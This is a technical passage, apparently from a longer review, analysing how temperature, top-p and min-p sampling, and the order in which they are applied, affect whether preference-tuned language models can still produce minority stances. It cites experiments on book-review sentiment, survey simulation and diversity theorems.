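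A fixed probability floor of 0.0003 removed 4.2% of the human choices and kept an average of 91 candidates per step, while top-p 0.95 removed 4.7% and kept 211. Top-p lets in many very improbable words when the distribution is flat and removes fairly probable ones when the model is confident, whereas a fixed floor applies the same cutoff in both cases. A low floor is therefore a better way than a very high top-p to admit a stance with a probability of 1% or 2% without also admitting the whole tail of less probable words.

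### Tests on tuned models

Yang and colleagues compared how much the top-p cutoff affects tuned and base models. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering science and mathematics exam questions, with top-p set to either 0.9 or 1.0 (no cutoff). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 0.9 and then at 1.0.

| Model | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5 → 77.6 | 77.5 → 75.9 |
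| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0 → 74.0 | 72.0 → 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0 → 61.5 | 57.5 → 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0 → 53.5 | 47.0 → 37.0 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | 66.3 → 65.7 | 62.7 → 59.7 |

At temperature 1.0, removing the cutoff lowered accuracy by 8.5 and 10 points in the base models and by 1.6 and 7 points in their tuned versions. This fits the idea that tuned models have less probability in the tail, but the small tuned model was still quite sensitive. It lost 19.8% of its accuracy between the default setting and the worst one, although Yang and colleagues put the variation in tuned models at typically under 10% across all four settings. The reported margins of about 2 to 5 points also make the smaller differences uncertain.

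Accuracy on exam questions measures variety only indirectly. Each question has one correct answer, so accuracy shows how much harm the tail does, but not whether the tail contains a second defensible position. A wider cutoff could let in new wordings without lowering accuracy, or lower accuracy by letting stray tokens into the model's calculations.

*The Alignment Tax* measured variety more directly. It had the tuned model Qwen3-14B answer 200 questions about common misconceptions ten times each at temperature 1.0, then counted the questions on which all ten answers were similar enough to form a single group. This happened on 28.5% of questions in the baseline, 30.0% with top-p 0.95 and 33.5% with top-p 0.9.

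The direction is expected, since a narrower cutoff leaves fewer alternatives, but the largest difference is only 10 questions out of 200. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.5% runs from 27% to 40%, which includes the baseline, and the paper reports no test that compares the settings question by question. The result is compatible with a small effect or none.

The grouping method is a bigger problem for studying stances. It treats two answers as similar if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of adjacent characters found in either answer occur in both. "Compulsory voting strengthens democracy" and "Compulsory voting weakens democracy" share about 71%, so they would count as the same answer. The grouping also depends on answer length. In a separate test on 50 questions, 32% had a single group when answers were limited to 40 tokens, compared with 8% when the limit was 200.

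*The Alignment Tax* concludes that other decoding methods can't undo the loss of variety. However, every alternative it tried was narrower than the baseline or used a lower temperature, so none tested widening. The paper describes the baseline only by its temperature. If the baseline had no cutoff, no setting could have been wider, and the 28.5% is what remains without a cutoff.

### Exact probabilities with and without a cutoff

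*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* separates the effect of the cutoff from that of the model more cleanly, because it calculates the probability of each answer instead of sampling. The task was to give a random whole number from 1 to 30. The study measured how far each model's probabilities were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to about 0.97 (always the same number). With no cutoff, the median was 0.20 for base models and 0.74 for tuned ones.

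Across 49 combinations of model and prompt format, adding top-p 0.95 at temperature 1.0 increased the distance by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082. Removing that cutoff would therefore restore only a small part of the difference in evenness between base and tuned models. In the most extreme case, the tuned Gemma 3 4B gave the number 17 a probability of 99.96% when its answer had to begin with "Answer:". Even without a cutoff, a user would need roughly 7,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing any other number.

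Top-p had a much stronger effect on one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, at a temperature of 0.7. On one computer, top-p 0.95 raised the probability of the model's favourite number from 58% to 80% and cut the count of numbers it could give from 30 to 5. On a second computer, which stored the model's values in a different format, the favourite rose only to 68% and the model could still give 11 numbers. The study attributes the difference to rounding, since a tiny change near the cutoff can decide whether a token stays. At temperature 1.0, the favourite rose only from 36% to 38%, and 21 numbers remained possible on both computers.

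The size of the effect at 0.7 probably depends on how this model starts its answers. It gave a bare number only about 15% of the time and often opened with a word such as "Sure", so most of the numbers ranked near the bottom of the list. A minority stance could also rank low when there are many stock openings, and a wider cutoff might then help more than the medians suggest. The study can't show whether this happens, because it tested only arbitrary numbers and no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

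Closed models generally don't expose the probabilities needed for such a calculation, but users can make a rough estimate by repeated sampling if the interface lets them turn the cutoffs off. If 300 separate attempts at the same question produce no answer for the other side, that side's share is probably below 1%, since an answer with a 1% share would be absent from all 300 only about 5% of the time. Loosening top-p or min-p can't raise that share, because both are already off.

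## What raising the temperature does to a suppressed position

Top-p and min-p cutoffs don't change the odds between the tokens they keep. Temperature raises those odds to the power $1/T$, so a higher temperature, unlike a change to either cutoff, can make a rare answer much more frequent.

### With only two answers

Suppose "yes" is $R$ times as likely as "no" at temperature 1. At temperature $T$ it is $R^{1/T}$ times as likely, so lifting "no" to a share $m$ takes

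$$T=\frac{\ln R}{\ln\frac{1-m}{m}}.$$

For the ideally tuned model with $\beta=0.1$ and an even start, $R$ is about 57.7 when 60% of raters prefer "yes" and 1,048,576 when 80% do. For "no" to have a 10% share, the odds must fall to 9 to 1, which requires a temperature of $\ln R/\ln 9$. That is 4.05/2.20, or about 1.85, in the 60/40 case and 13.86/2.20, or about 6.3, in the 80/20 case.

At $T=10$ the model gives exactly the raters' shares, 40% and 20%. Tuning raised the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$, and sampling at a temperature of $1/\beta$ reverses this by taking the corresponding root. It also takes that root of the reference model's own odds, so a starting preference of 9 to 1 would shrink to about 1.25 to 1.

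On a very lopsided question, raising the temperature can make the minority answer much more likely but still too rare to notice. In the 80/20 case, going from 1.0 to 1.5 makes "no" about a hundred times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A user who draws 50 answers at each setting will almost certainly see none, and could easily conclude that tuning has made temperature useless. Some published results seem to support that conclusion. La Rosa cites Renze and Guven (2024), who found no effect of temperature between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice problems, and Grover (2026), who concluded that instruction tuning is the main reason a model is robust to temperature. But temperature can change the odds a lot without changing which answer usually comes up, and the formula is the same for tuned and base models.

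### With the rest of the vocabulary

A real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense as an answer. If there are 100,000 of them, each a billionth as likely as "yes", their combined probability at temperature 1 is 0.01%. At 1.85, each is about 14 millionths as likely as "yes", and together they are 1.4 times as likely as "yes". The table shows the share of "no" with and without this invented tail, and the tail's share in the 60/40 case.

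| Temperature | "No", 60/40, no tail | "No", 60/40, with tail | "No", 80/20, no tail | "No", 80/20, with tail | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.000095% | 0.000095% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 5.7% | 0.010% | 0.009% | 9% |
| 1.85 | 10% | 4.5% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 55% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 6.3 | 34% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005% | 20% | 0.002% | over 99.9% |

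With the tail included, "no" peaks at about 6% in the 60/40 case, near a temperature of 1.6, and never gets above about 0.024% in the 80/20 case. Beyond each peak, raising the temperature makes "no" rarer, because it shifts probability toward unlikely tokens in general, and the tail contains 100,000 of them while "no" is a single token.

The temperature at which the tail overtakes the top token depends on how many tokens the tail contains and how improbable each one is. If $n$ tokens each have a fraction $\epsilon$ of the top token's probability at $T=1$, their combined probability equals the top token's at $T=\ln(1/\epsilon)/\ln n$. That temperature is 1.8 in this example, and it would be 2.4 if each tail token were a thousand times less probable.

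### Which comes first, the temperature or the cutoff

A cutoff can remove the tail, but the result depends on the order of the two operations. If min-p comes after temperature, it compares ratios that temperature has already flattened, so a token stays when

$$\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1/T}\ge p_{\text{base}},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{p_i}{p_{\max}}\ge p_{\text{base}}^{\,T}.$$

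With min-p 0.05 and a temperature of 1.85, the threshold on the original ratio drops from 0.05 to about 0.004. In the 60/40 case, "no" has a ratio of 0.017, so it stays while the tail is removed, and it gets its full 10%. The combination also works in the 80/20 case at a temperature of 6.3, where the threshold is about 6 billionths and "no" is well above it but the tail is below. The margin is thin, though, because raising the temperature from 6.9 to 7 lets in all 100,000 tail tokens at once and cuts "no" from 12% to 0.003%. A stricter min-p of 0.2 would keep them out even at a temperature of 10, where the raters' 80/20 split would come back.

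In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, which uses a real model and a sentence about rainbows, a temperature of 3 followed by min-p raised the probability of "sunlight" from 1.3% to 19.1%. The starting figure is close to the 1.7% for "no". With top-p, which kept more of the unlikely words, "sunlight" reached only 9.0%. Top-p is poor at cutting the tail at high temperatures because it has to keep adding tokens until their combined probability reaches its threshold. In the invented example at a temperature of 1.85, top-p 0.95 would keep about nine-tenths of the tail.

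If the cutoff comes first, as it does by default in llama.cpp, min-p 0.05 removes "no" before the temperature is applied, leaving only "yes" at any temperature. Getting the same result as 0.05 gives in the other order requires lowering min-p to about 0.004. The advantage of applying the cutoff first is that the set of candidates doesn't grow with temperature, so raising the temperature alone can't admit unlikely tokens.

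Some newer samplers are designed to keep the same tokens at every temperature. Top-nσ, which La Rosa includes in his tests, keeps tokens whose logit lies within $n$ standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature divides the gaps and the standard deviation by the same number, so the set doesn't change. Two samplers from 2026, p-less sampling and Min-k, are also meant to keep a set that doesn't depend on temperature. For a suppressed stance, these rules have the same drawback as a cutoff applied before temperature, because "no" must already qualify at temperature 1.

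Either order works only if the minority answer is more likely than the unusable tokens. Suppose that in the 80/20 case, 30 unusable tokens are each one hundred-thousandth as likely as "yes", which makes each about ten times as likely as "no". Any cutoff that keeps "no" then also keeps all 30. At a temperature of 6.3, the unusable tokens would together have 81% of the probability, and "no" would have 1.9%.

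### Evening out words does not even out stances

So far each stance has had one word. The larger toy model has fifteen first words, of which "No" always leads to an answer against compulsory voting and the other fourteen mostly lead to answers in favour. If a cutoff removes everything else and the temperature of the first word rises without limit, each word gets a probability of one fifteenth. The stance mass of no is then

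$$\frac{1+0.02+12\times0.04}{15}=10\%.$$

No temperature at that token position can do better, even though the model was evenly split between the stances before tuning. Raising the temperature moves all tokens towards equal probability, so if most of the usable openings belong to one side, that side keeps most of the answers. Temperature therefore works best on a forced-choice question with one label per option.

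Slocum and colleagues similarly write that ordinary temperature effectively corrects small-scale losses of diversity, such as in the next token on a multiple-choice question, but that fluency and quality fall quickly in longer outputs.

### One temperature for the whole text

The sampler applies the same temperature to every token, including the many that have nothing to do with the stance. Raising the temperature to only 1.2 would increase the probability of "no" from 1.7% to 3.3% at the token that decides the stance. If the invented tail were present at each step of a 200-token essay, about 46% of essays would contain at least one tail token at that temperature.

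Min-p removes the tail, but some wrong tokens are likely enough to survive it. Suppose the model gets a date or name right 99% of the time, with a single wrong alternative at 1%. At a temperature of 1.85, the wrong token's probability rises to 7.7%, and min-p 0.05 keeps it. An essay with ten such facts would contain an error 55% of the time instead of 10%. The sampler can't raise the 1.7% "no" while holding down the 1% wrong date, because it distinguishes tokens only by their probability.

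Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had tuned with DPO at $\beta=0.1$. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, the model kept using the same doctor's name and family relationship. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but many contained strings that aren't words. One began with a doctor taking her sibling's hand and ended in fragments of program code.

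They also scored 16 answers to each of 500 prompts on three measures of diversity and three of quality. They raised the temperature to 1.5 without a cutoff, 1.7 with top-p 0.9, 2.5 with top-k 180 and 4 with min-p 0.1. Above those temperatures, nearly all the answers were nonsense. Their own training method gave a better trade-off than plain temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, but it beat every combination of temperature and cutoff in only six.

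In the same paper's experiment on opinions, the model wrote 32 free-text responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4o mini scored them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Scores for the same statement were more spread out at temperature 1.4 than at 1.0. This is some evidence that temperature can change the stance of free text, but it's hard to say how much, because some of the spread comes from the judge having to score half-legible text. One response, on whether class divides people more than nationality, broke down into run-together words and scraps of web pages but still got a 4.

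Their mathematics results show most clearly how narrow the useful temperature range can be. For a second DPO model, they took the hardest grade-school problems and checked whether any of 128 attempts was correct. The model solved 48.8% of them at temperature 1.0, 54.1% at 1.1 and 21.7% at 1.2. A rare correct solution is a fair analogue of a rare stance. Raising the temperature to 1.1 recovered some correct solutions, but raising it to 1.2 lost more than had been gained.

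Slocum and colleagues contrast token temperature with a temperature on whole answers, which raises each answer's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales. This keeps answers in their original order of probability, while token temperature can reorder them. An ordinary sampler can't apply a temperature to whole answers because rescaling requires summing over all possible answers, so they train the model towards the rescaled distribution.

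Applying temperature to whole answers isn't neutral between stances either. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and always finishes the same way, and opens with "No" 40% of the time and finishes in one of two equally likely ways. A temperature of 2 applied to each token raises "No" to 45%. Applied to whole answers, the same temperature weights each answer by the square root of its probability (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2) and raises "No" to 54%, because that stance has more wordings.

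### Order and shape

As part of a study of 14 language models, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models rank valid next tokens above invalid ones, where a token is valid if some acceptable answer continues from it. In its terms, a model is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one, and shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that follow from it. Cutoffs such as top-p and min-p can't separate valid tokens from invalid ones when the order is wrong, and changing the temperature fails when the distribution is badly shaped, with a sharp peak and a long tail.

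A sampler gets two scores, validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability of acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers the model gives (the exponential of their entropy) divided by the number of acceptable answers that exist. For example, if a model is asked for a random US state and its answers are as varied as a uniform choice among 5 of the 50 states, its diversity is 0.1.

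Researchers tested whether models rank valid next tokens, those that can lead to a good response, above invalid ones on open-ended requests such as stories and jokes. They forced a model to use a particular next token, let it finish by always taking its most likely token, and had a judge model grade the result. In one story that Qwen3.5-35B had begun with "In", its top choice, "2045", led to a good story, as did "Obsidian" at rank 201, "Eco-Station" at rank 10,002 and "cartoons" at rank 42,273. Some tokens ranked between them failed. Lowering the cutoff let in invalid tokens faster than valid ones. This trade-off between including valid tokens and excluding invalid ones got worse over the second and third tokens, and larger models were only slightly better.

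These labels are approximate. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 81% of 100 texts, and it penalized any grammatical error. A token can also fail because the model continues poorly from it, although results were nearly the same when Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled ten continuations per token instead of one.

Their two theorems describe how small losses build up over a text. The theorem on order applies to every rule that keeps the top of the ranked list, however it sets the cutoff. Suppose that, at many positions, excluding invalid tokens also excludes a fixed fraction of the valid continuations. Then a rule that produces mostly valid texts can reach only a share of the valid texts, and that share shrinks exponentially with the number of such positions. At a loss of 10% per position, about 12% of the valid texts remain reachable after twenty positions. The proof assumes that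 the sampler draws evenly from the tokens it keeps.

The theorem on shape assumes that the order is perfect and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Any temperature low enough to keep nearly all texts valid then leaves the distribution steep, and diversity falls exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice. As the tolerance for invalid text approaches zero, the limit on diversity halves with each such position. If a single position has two valid tokens and the factor is $q$, the invalid tokens have a total probability of $q^2$. Keeping that total to 1% requires $q=0.1$, so the second valid token gets a tenth of the first one's probability, or about 9% of the valid total. If "yes" and "no" were those two tokens, no temperature could raise "no" above about 9% without making more than 1% of answers invalid.

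Probabilities in real distributions don't fall by a constant factor all the way down, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues present that steady decline as a convenient simplification. The invented tail in the 60/40 case doesn't follow it either. Min-p could separate "no" from the tail there because the gap between them was wide.

They also built two "oracles", samplers that use information no real sampler has. The first draws the first two tokens of a text only from those their test labelled valid. It reached a semantic diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for both top-p and no cutoff, each at its best setting that kept validity at 0.8 or more. The spreads are 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it supports the claim that cutoffs discard usable tokens that lead to different texts.

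The other oracle is given only the number of valid tokens at each step and keeps that many from the top of the model's ranking. When a Llama model had to name a random US state, this oracle achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary cutoffs failed because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. For random digits, the oracle falls short of high diversity according to the paper's main text, but the appendix describes it as close to ideal for unrestricted digits and short of ideal when the digits must meet a condition on their sum.

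The state-naming result is encouraging for a single forced choice where the user knows exactly how many options are acceptable. It also gives reason to limit the paper's broader claim, that no rule based on keeping top-ranked tokens can effectively recover diversity, to longer and more open tasks.

None of these tasks involves opposed positions. All acceptable answers count equally, so a model could improve its diversity by finding many new ways to argue for yes. The study also doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of earlier training, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave for future work. It offers only indirect evidence about stances, by showing that useful low-ranked tokens are often mixed in with tokens worth discarding. A suppressed "no" may be one of those useful tokens.

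### Why more randomness is not more coverage

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of temperature in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They compare a model with the distribution it is meant to match, measuring precision (the share of the model's texts that are plausible under that target distribution) and recall (the share of the target that the model covers). Recall, unlike entropy, does not rise when random noise is added.

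Verine and colleagues' main theorem puts a ceiling on both quantities, which falls as temperature rises and is lower when acceptable texts are a smaller fraction of all possible texts. As temperature approaches infinity, every token becomes equally likely. If 100 out of 100,000 tokens are acceptable at each step, a three-token text is then acceptable once in a billion attempts. To check that real targets are this sparse, they used a strong model as a stand-in for the target. An estimated 0.03% of the vocabulary held 90% of the model's probability on programming problems, compared with 3.86% on stories.

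The paper then considers a model that is correct everywhere except at two token positions. At one, it gives some good tokens too little probability, and at the other, it gives bad tokens a little probability. Raising the temperature helps at the first and hurts at the second. Recall typically rises, peaks and then falls below its level at temperature 1. In the paper's experiments, a small model trained on multiplication with some numbers under-represented showed this pattern. On programming contests and story writing, recall rose little or not at all before it fell.

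Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train for coverage and then lower the temperature to regain quality. With one of their training objectives, a 1-billion-parameter model's recall on stories rose from 8.9 to 12.6 while precision stayed at about 81. The under-represented numbers are a reasonable parallel to a suppressed stance, though their under-representation is much milder than odds of a million to one. None of the experiments involved preference tuning for opinions.

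Matching a model's entropy to that of human text wouldn't necessarily restore a suppressed position either. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) found that models with public training data produced less diverse text than that data contained, even without a sampling cutoff. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared its next few tokens with those in the original. For OLMo, the training data had an effective 339 distinguishable continuations, while sampling from the model's full distribution gave 297. Pythia and GPT-Neo had smaller gaps of about 8%.

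A higher temperature could close such a gap in total entropy without restoring the original distribution. In the 60/40 case with the invented tail, the base model's even split had an entropy of 1 bit. The tuned model also reaches 1 bit at a temperature of about 1.39, with 92% for "yes", 5% for "no" and 3% for the tail, but most of the added uncertainty is about which stray token will appear.

### The dispute over min-p at high temperature

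Min-p's reputation rests on high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues had Mistral 7B solve grade-school mathematics problems and obtained the following percentages of correct answers.

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p is clearly more accurate than top-p at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, but it still loses about half of its accuracy between 0.7 and 1.5. Raising "no" to 10% takes a temperature of 1.85, which falls between the rows with 18.4% and 6.2% accuracy, so the setting that works for one token would badly damage this model's reasoning over a longer text.

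On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy at a temperature of 3 was 24.6% with min-p but fell to 0.5% with top-p. Guessing scores 25%, so min-p kept the model's answers in a usable form at that temperature, but they were no more accurate than chance.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch dispute min-p's claimed advantage in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). According to La Rosa, they searched the same number of settings for every sampler and found min-p's gains indistinguishable from those of the others. This is consistent with the table, because min-p can outperform other samplers at a fixed temperature of 1.5 and still have no advantage when each sampler may use its best temperature, which for mathematics is a low one. Someone trying to bring back a suppressed stance has a reason to want the high temperature, so the fixed-temperature comparison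 is more relevant to them.

La Rosa's own experiments partly reconcile the two sides. He ran thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, six lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. Most of the answers that the six fragile models lost ran to the length limit or never stated a choice, and the share of wrong choices didn't rise. At 1.3, the best cutoff for each fragile model he tested brought accuracy back to within six points of its 0.7 level. For six models that held their accuracy, no cutoff improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0.

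So the gains from min-p are real, but they come from repairing damage that the temperature caused. The temperature at which that damage starts also varies with the training recipe. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which comes from the same base model, lost 19. A temperature that is safe for one tuned model may therefore not be safe for another. La Rosa measured only accuracy, so his results show how high the temperature can go before accuracy drops, but not whether any other stance appears before the model breaks down.

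### Heating only some of the tokens

One could raise the temperature only on the tokens where it helps, but it is difficult to know which tokens those are. In the fifteen-word toy model, a temperature of 2 on the first word alone raises the stance mass of "no" from 2% to 6%, and the rest of the essay, written at temperature 1, is as fluent as before.

Troshin and colleagues propose a version of this for mathematics. Their selective sampling switches between greedy decoding and a high temperature, using a small classifier trained on problems with checkable solutions to predict how likely a random draw at the current position is to make the answer wrong. Because a token that changes the final answer is a risk in arithmetic, the classifier learns to favor greedy decoding at those positions. On a contested question, this may block the tokens that a user looking for another stance needs.

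Raising the temperature only at tokens where the model is uncertain doesn't bring back a suppressed position either, because suppression leaves little uncertainty. A 98/2 choice between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.14 bits, the same as a 98/2 choice between a correct date and a wrong one. A rule based on entropy would skip both and raise the temperature where several wordings are likely.

A user who already knows that the first word decides the stance can generate that word at a high temperature and the rest at 1. But the user could also simply write "No" as the first word and let the model continue, which changes the model's input, not the sampling settings.

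## Experiments on opinions: do sampler settings change the positions that appear?

The calculations so far predict that a wider cutoff will do little to bring back a suppressed stance, and that a higher temperature can do more, mainly on forced-choice questions. Several research groups have varied these settings and measured the sentiment of book reviews or the answers to surveys of values. Most found small effects, but few experiments went above a temperature of 1, and only one varied a cutoff.

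### Book reviews that are almost always positive

Readers disagree about whether a book is good, and they express their positions in reviews as free text. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) had five language models review 742 books, ten times each at every setting. The settings combined temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 with top-p values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00 (no cutoff). For comparison, they took ten human reviews of each book from the website Goodreads. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative.

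The study's main measure is the share of books whose average label was above 0.95, where 1 is positive and 0 is negative. With at most ten reviews per book, that means every review was positive. This share also gives a rough estimate of how likely a negative review still is. If a fraction $q$ of reviews is negative, ten in a row are positive with probability $(1-q)^{10}$, so a share of 82.1% corresponds to a $q$ of about 2%. If $q$ varies between books, its average must be higher, so the last column of the table gives minimums. The models ran at a temperature of 1.2 with no cutoff.

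| Reviewer | Training | Books with only positive reviews | Negative reviews, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | – | 2.8% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | base model | 5.9% | 25% |
| Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 13B with SFT | 44.7% | 8% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Llama 2 13B with SFT and RLHF | 82.1% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | tuned by OpenAI | 100% | – |

Llama 2 chat's split is close to the toy model's 98/2. But the classifier was right only 91.3% of the time on a standard test, so a share this small may include misclassified reviews. GPT-4 wrote about 7,400 reviews and the classifier labeled none of them negative, which puts GPT-4's share of negative reviews below about 0.05%.

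Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity more than SFT does. Their comparison of Vicuna with Llama 2 chat is suggestive, but different developers tuned the two models separately from the same base model. They used different data, which may explain part of the gap.

Looser sampling widened the range of sentiment in reviews from Llama 2 chat and Vicuna, but a large gap remained between the model and human reviews even at the loosest setting. The OpenAI models' reviews stayed almost uniformly positive at every setting. Asking Llama 2 chat to write as one of ten celebrities, such as Margaret Atwood or Trevor Noah, cut the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1% at the same sampler settings.

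The loosest settings also produced a lot of unusable text. Wu and colleagues discarded reviews with a perplexity above 20, which means that each token was, on average, as hard for a language model to predict as a choice among more than 20 equally likely tokens. The next table shows the percentage of reviews from the plain prompt that passed this filter.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p 0.90 | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.98 | No cutoff |
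|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 1.0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.5 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 74.3 | 51.2 |
| Vicuna | 1.0 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.5 | 87.1 | 83.5 | 76.6 | 68.0 |

At a temperature of 1.0, removing the cutoff barely reduced the quality of Llama 2 chat's output. At 1.5, removing it meant losing half the reviews, because the higher temperature had made so many unusable tokens more probable.

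This filter makes the results at temperature 1.5 hard to interpret. Suppose the higher temperature doubled the share of negative reviews from 2% to 4%, but the filter left only five reviews per book instead of ten. The share of books with only positive reviews would stay at about 82%, hiding the increase. The filter may also remove negative reviews more often than positive ones, since a tuned model assigns them lower probability. Wu and colleagues flag the settings with few valid reviews and reasonably regard them as impractical, but the sentiment figures at those settings may understate the effect of temperature.

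They also tried raising the temperature mainly at the start of each review, lowering it from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. This didn't increase diversity either. But a starting temperature of 10 is so extreme that this is a poor test of the milder idea of raising the temperature only at the token that decides the stance.

### Surveys at temperatures up to 1

Surveys are easier to score, because the model only has to choose a number on a scale. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including details such as country, age, religion and trust in others, and asked the model to answer as that person. The test used 10,000 of these prompts, covering twelve countries and six questions.

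Ziaei varied the temperature for two models, Tulu 3 70B and Qwen 3.5 9B, after giving both extra DPO training on other questions from the same survey. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the described person's, and the rejected answer was a different one given by someone else.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the same survey and drew 500 answers to each. In one version, the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives. In the other, they used OpinionGPT, which adapts Phi-3-mini to such groups with add-ons trained on posts from matching Reddit forums.

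| Model | Temperature | Spread of answers | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, survey DPO | 0 → 1.0 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, survey DPO | 0 → 1.0 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted as a group | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.068 → 0.078 | 0.235 → 0.213 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.104 → 0.112 | 0.223 → 0.192 |

The two studies use different units. Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, so 1 would mean the model's answers vary as much as people's. Williams and colleagues give the variance of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Both measure the distance between two distributions mainly by how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other, but only Williams and colleagues divide this by the length of the scale.

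Neither sweep raised the temperature above 1, so neither flattened the model's distribution. They test only whether a low temperature was suppressing answers that the model still gave a fair amount of probability.

Low temperature suppressed few alternative answers in Ziaei's models. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers and 7.1% of Qwen's, and two greedy runs of Qwen already differed on 1.3%. For Tulu, this means the top answer had an average probability of about 96%. People's answers varied far more, since even within one country about 37% of respondents gave an answer other than the most common one.

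At Ziaei's setting of $\beta=0.05$, ideal DPO training that started from even odds would turn a 60/40 split among people with the same description into odds of about 3,300 to 1. The actual models are much less extreme, and the test used questions they hadn't trained on.

Ziaei concludes that sampling temperature can't recover the lost spread, but limits this claim to the range tested and notes that the sweep left out top-p, min-p and temperatures above 1. Higher temperatures could have a larger effect. On a question with two options, an answer with a probability of 3.7% would rise to about 10% at a temperature of 1.5 and 16% at 2. These figures are rough because 3.7% is an average and the certainty varied a lot between questions. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, Tulu gave the lowest possible rating for all 1,544 respondents under greedy decoding, while Qwen's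 answers were as spread out as people's.

The main contrary evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who found that the match to people's answers improved at every step as temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, by 9% overall for the prompted groups and 14% for OpinionGPT. At low temperatures, some questions got the same answer in all 500 samples. This happened much less at higher temperatures, but markedly more answers matched none of the options. At 0.9, the setting they chose for their main experiment, 5% to 6% of the prompted model's answers were invalid, compared with 6% to 14% for OpinionGPT and under 3% for people.

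The reduction in single-answer questions is real, but it can happen without a minority answer becoming common. Suppose an answer has a 1% probability at a temperature of 1. It is almost certain to appear at least once in 500 samples. At 0.6, its probability falls to 0.05%, and it appears in only about one in five batches of 500. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 would mean the question no longer counted as single-answer, even though 99% of samples would still give the same answer.

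The increase in spread is also modest compared with the effect of option order in the same experiment. Reversing the options shifted the model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale, so Williams and colleagues used the reversed order for half of all samples. For the prompted groups, mixing two batches whose averages differ by that much adds about 0.01 to the variance, as much as the whole rise from 0.068 to 0.078. This added variance comes from the model's preference for a place in the list, not from a wider range of opinions.

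### Spread from the sampler and spread from the prompt

The answers of a simulated population can vary because the sampler draws different answers to the same prompt or because different prompts lead to different answers. At a temperature of 0, all of the spread in Ziaei's results comes from the descriptions of respondents, and Tulu's answers still had half as much spread as the human answers.

Ziaei ran the same greedy test on versions of Tulu from before the extra survey training. The spread of answers was 1.22 times the human spread in the Llama 3.1 70B base model, 0.59 times after SFT, 0.64 times after DPO, and 0.60 times after the final reinforcement learning stage. As in several of the entropy measurements, most of the loss came with SFT. These are single greedy answers, though, so they don't show how much probability the other options kept at each stage.

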